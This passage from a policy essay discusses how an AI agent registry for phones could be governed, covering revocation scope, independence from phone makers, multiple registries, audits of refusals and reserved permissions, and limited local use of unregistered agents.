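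A registry could limit the damage by recording the reason for each revocation and using it to decide how far the revocation reaches. If there were evidence that an agent steals money, the registry would stop it everywhere. If one country issued a legal order against an agent, the registry would block new installations there and leave existing copies running, unless the order required more. The registry could publish both kinds of revocation in its log and name the authority that requested each one. A determined government could still insist on secrecy or have its order labelled as a safety measure, but outsiders would at least have a record to challenge.

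### Who should run the registry

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan, Ezell and colleagues, examines identifiers, live monitoring and activity logs for agents, and discusses how each could affect privacy and the concentration of power. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South, Marro and colleagues, starts from the user instead of the platform. It extends the standards that let people log in to one website through another, so that an agent carries proof of who authorised it and for what. A hotel could accept this proof from Mei's agent without asking whether Apple or Google had approved the agent's developer. The proof doesn't make the agent safe to run on her phone, so it mostly complements a registry rather than replacing it.

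The main ways to restrain a registry each deal with a different part of its power:

| Arrangement | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An independent operator | A maker's power to refuse its competitors | The maker still decides which registry its phones trust |
| Several accepted registries | One registry's power to shut out a developer | A careless registry may admit fraudsters |
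| Published criteria and deadlines | Arbitrary refusals and delays | Vague criteria still allow both |
| Outside audits | Hidden unequal treatment | Harm done before the audit |
| The same manifest rules for the maker's agent | Permissions reserved for the maker | Which app agents the system agent chooses |
| A route for unregistered agents | The registry's veto | Scammers may talk people into using it |

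It is hard to make the registry independent of phone makers. A phone's maker installs the registry's root key, so a maker that disliked an independent registry's decision could switch to another registry in the next system update. A contract or a law would have to prevent this. The registry's operator also needs money, and if two phone makers supply most of it, they keep much of their influence.

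If there are several registries, somebody has to decide which ones phones accept. Browser makers already do this for the authorities that issue website certificates. They publish their requirements, demand regular outside audits, and drop authorities that fail them. Mozilla also discusses applications in public before it decides. A similar system for agents would let Larkstay apply to another registry after an unfair refusal, provided that phones accepted each registry only for its own agents. It would also reduce what one government could achieve by pressuring one registry operator.

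EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) suggests taking the admission criteria from public law. Any assistant could have the same access as ordinary apps, but deep access to the system would require certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. Google would then have less control over the test its competitors must pass. General product-security rules may not cover weaknesses specific to agents, such as obeying hidden text, so certifiers would need additional tests.

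Auditors can't rely on approval rates alone, because there are few rival assistants. Suppose a registry approves 80 of 100 ordinary agents but only 6 of 10 rival assistants. Even if the registry treated everyone alike, a gap that large would appear more than one time in ten. Auditors would have to read the refusals, compare the evidence with similar cases and check how long each applicant waited.

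It is much easier to check whether the maker reserves permissions for itself. Let *M* be the set of permissions that the maker's own agent uses, and *O* the set that a qualified outside agent can obtain. The reserved permissions are

R = M \ O

which means everything in *M* that isn't in *O*. On Android today, R includes screen automation through Computer Control. The maker could publish a signed manifest for its own agent, and the registry could require a specific security reason for every entry in R. Outsiders could then test the claim by requesting the same permission.

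This comparison misses differences in quality. A rival agent might have permission to act in other apps but wait three seconds longer for each action, or have to show the user four extra warnings. Auditors would therefore have to run the same tasks with both agents and measure the delays, failures and prompts. They would also have to record which app agents the system agent calls and whether their developers pay the phone's maker.

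Unregistered agents could run under much tighter limits than registered ones. If Mei's friend Jun wrote an agent, her phone could sign a local card for it that is valid only on that phone and gives no access to payments, messages or other apps. She could give the agent access to a folder or a website herself. For anything more, the phone could impose a delay like Google's. This procedure should be part of the operating system so that the maker can't quietly withdraw it through a background update. The registry could still publish the hashes of known malicious agents, and phones could refuse those exact programs without knowing who wrote them. An attacker could get around this by changing a few bytes.
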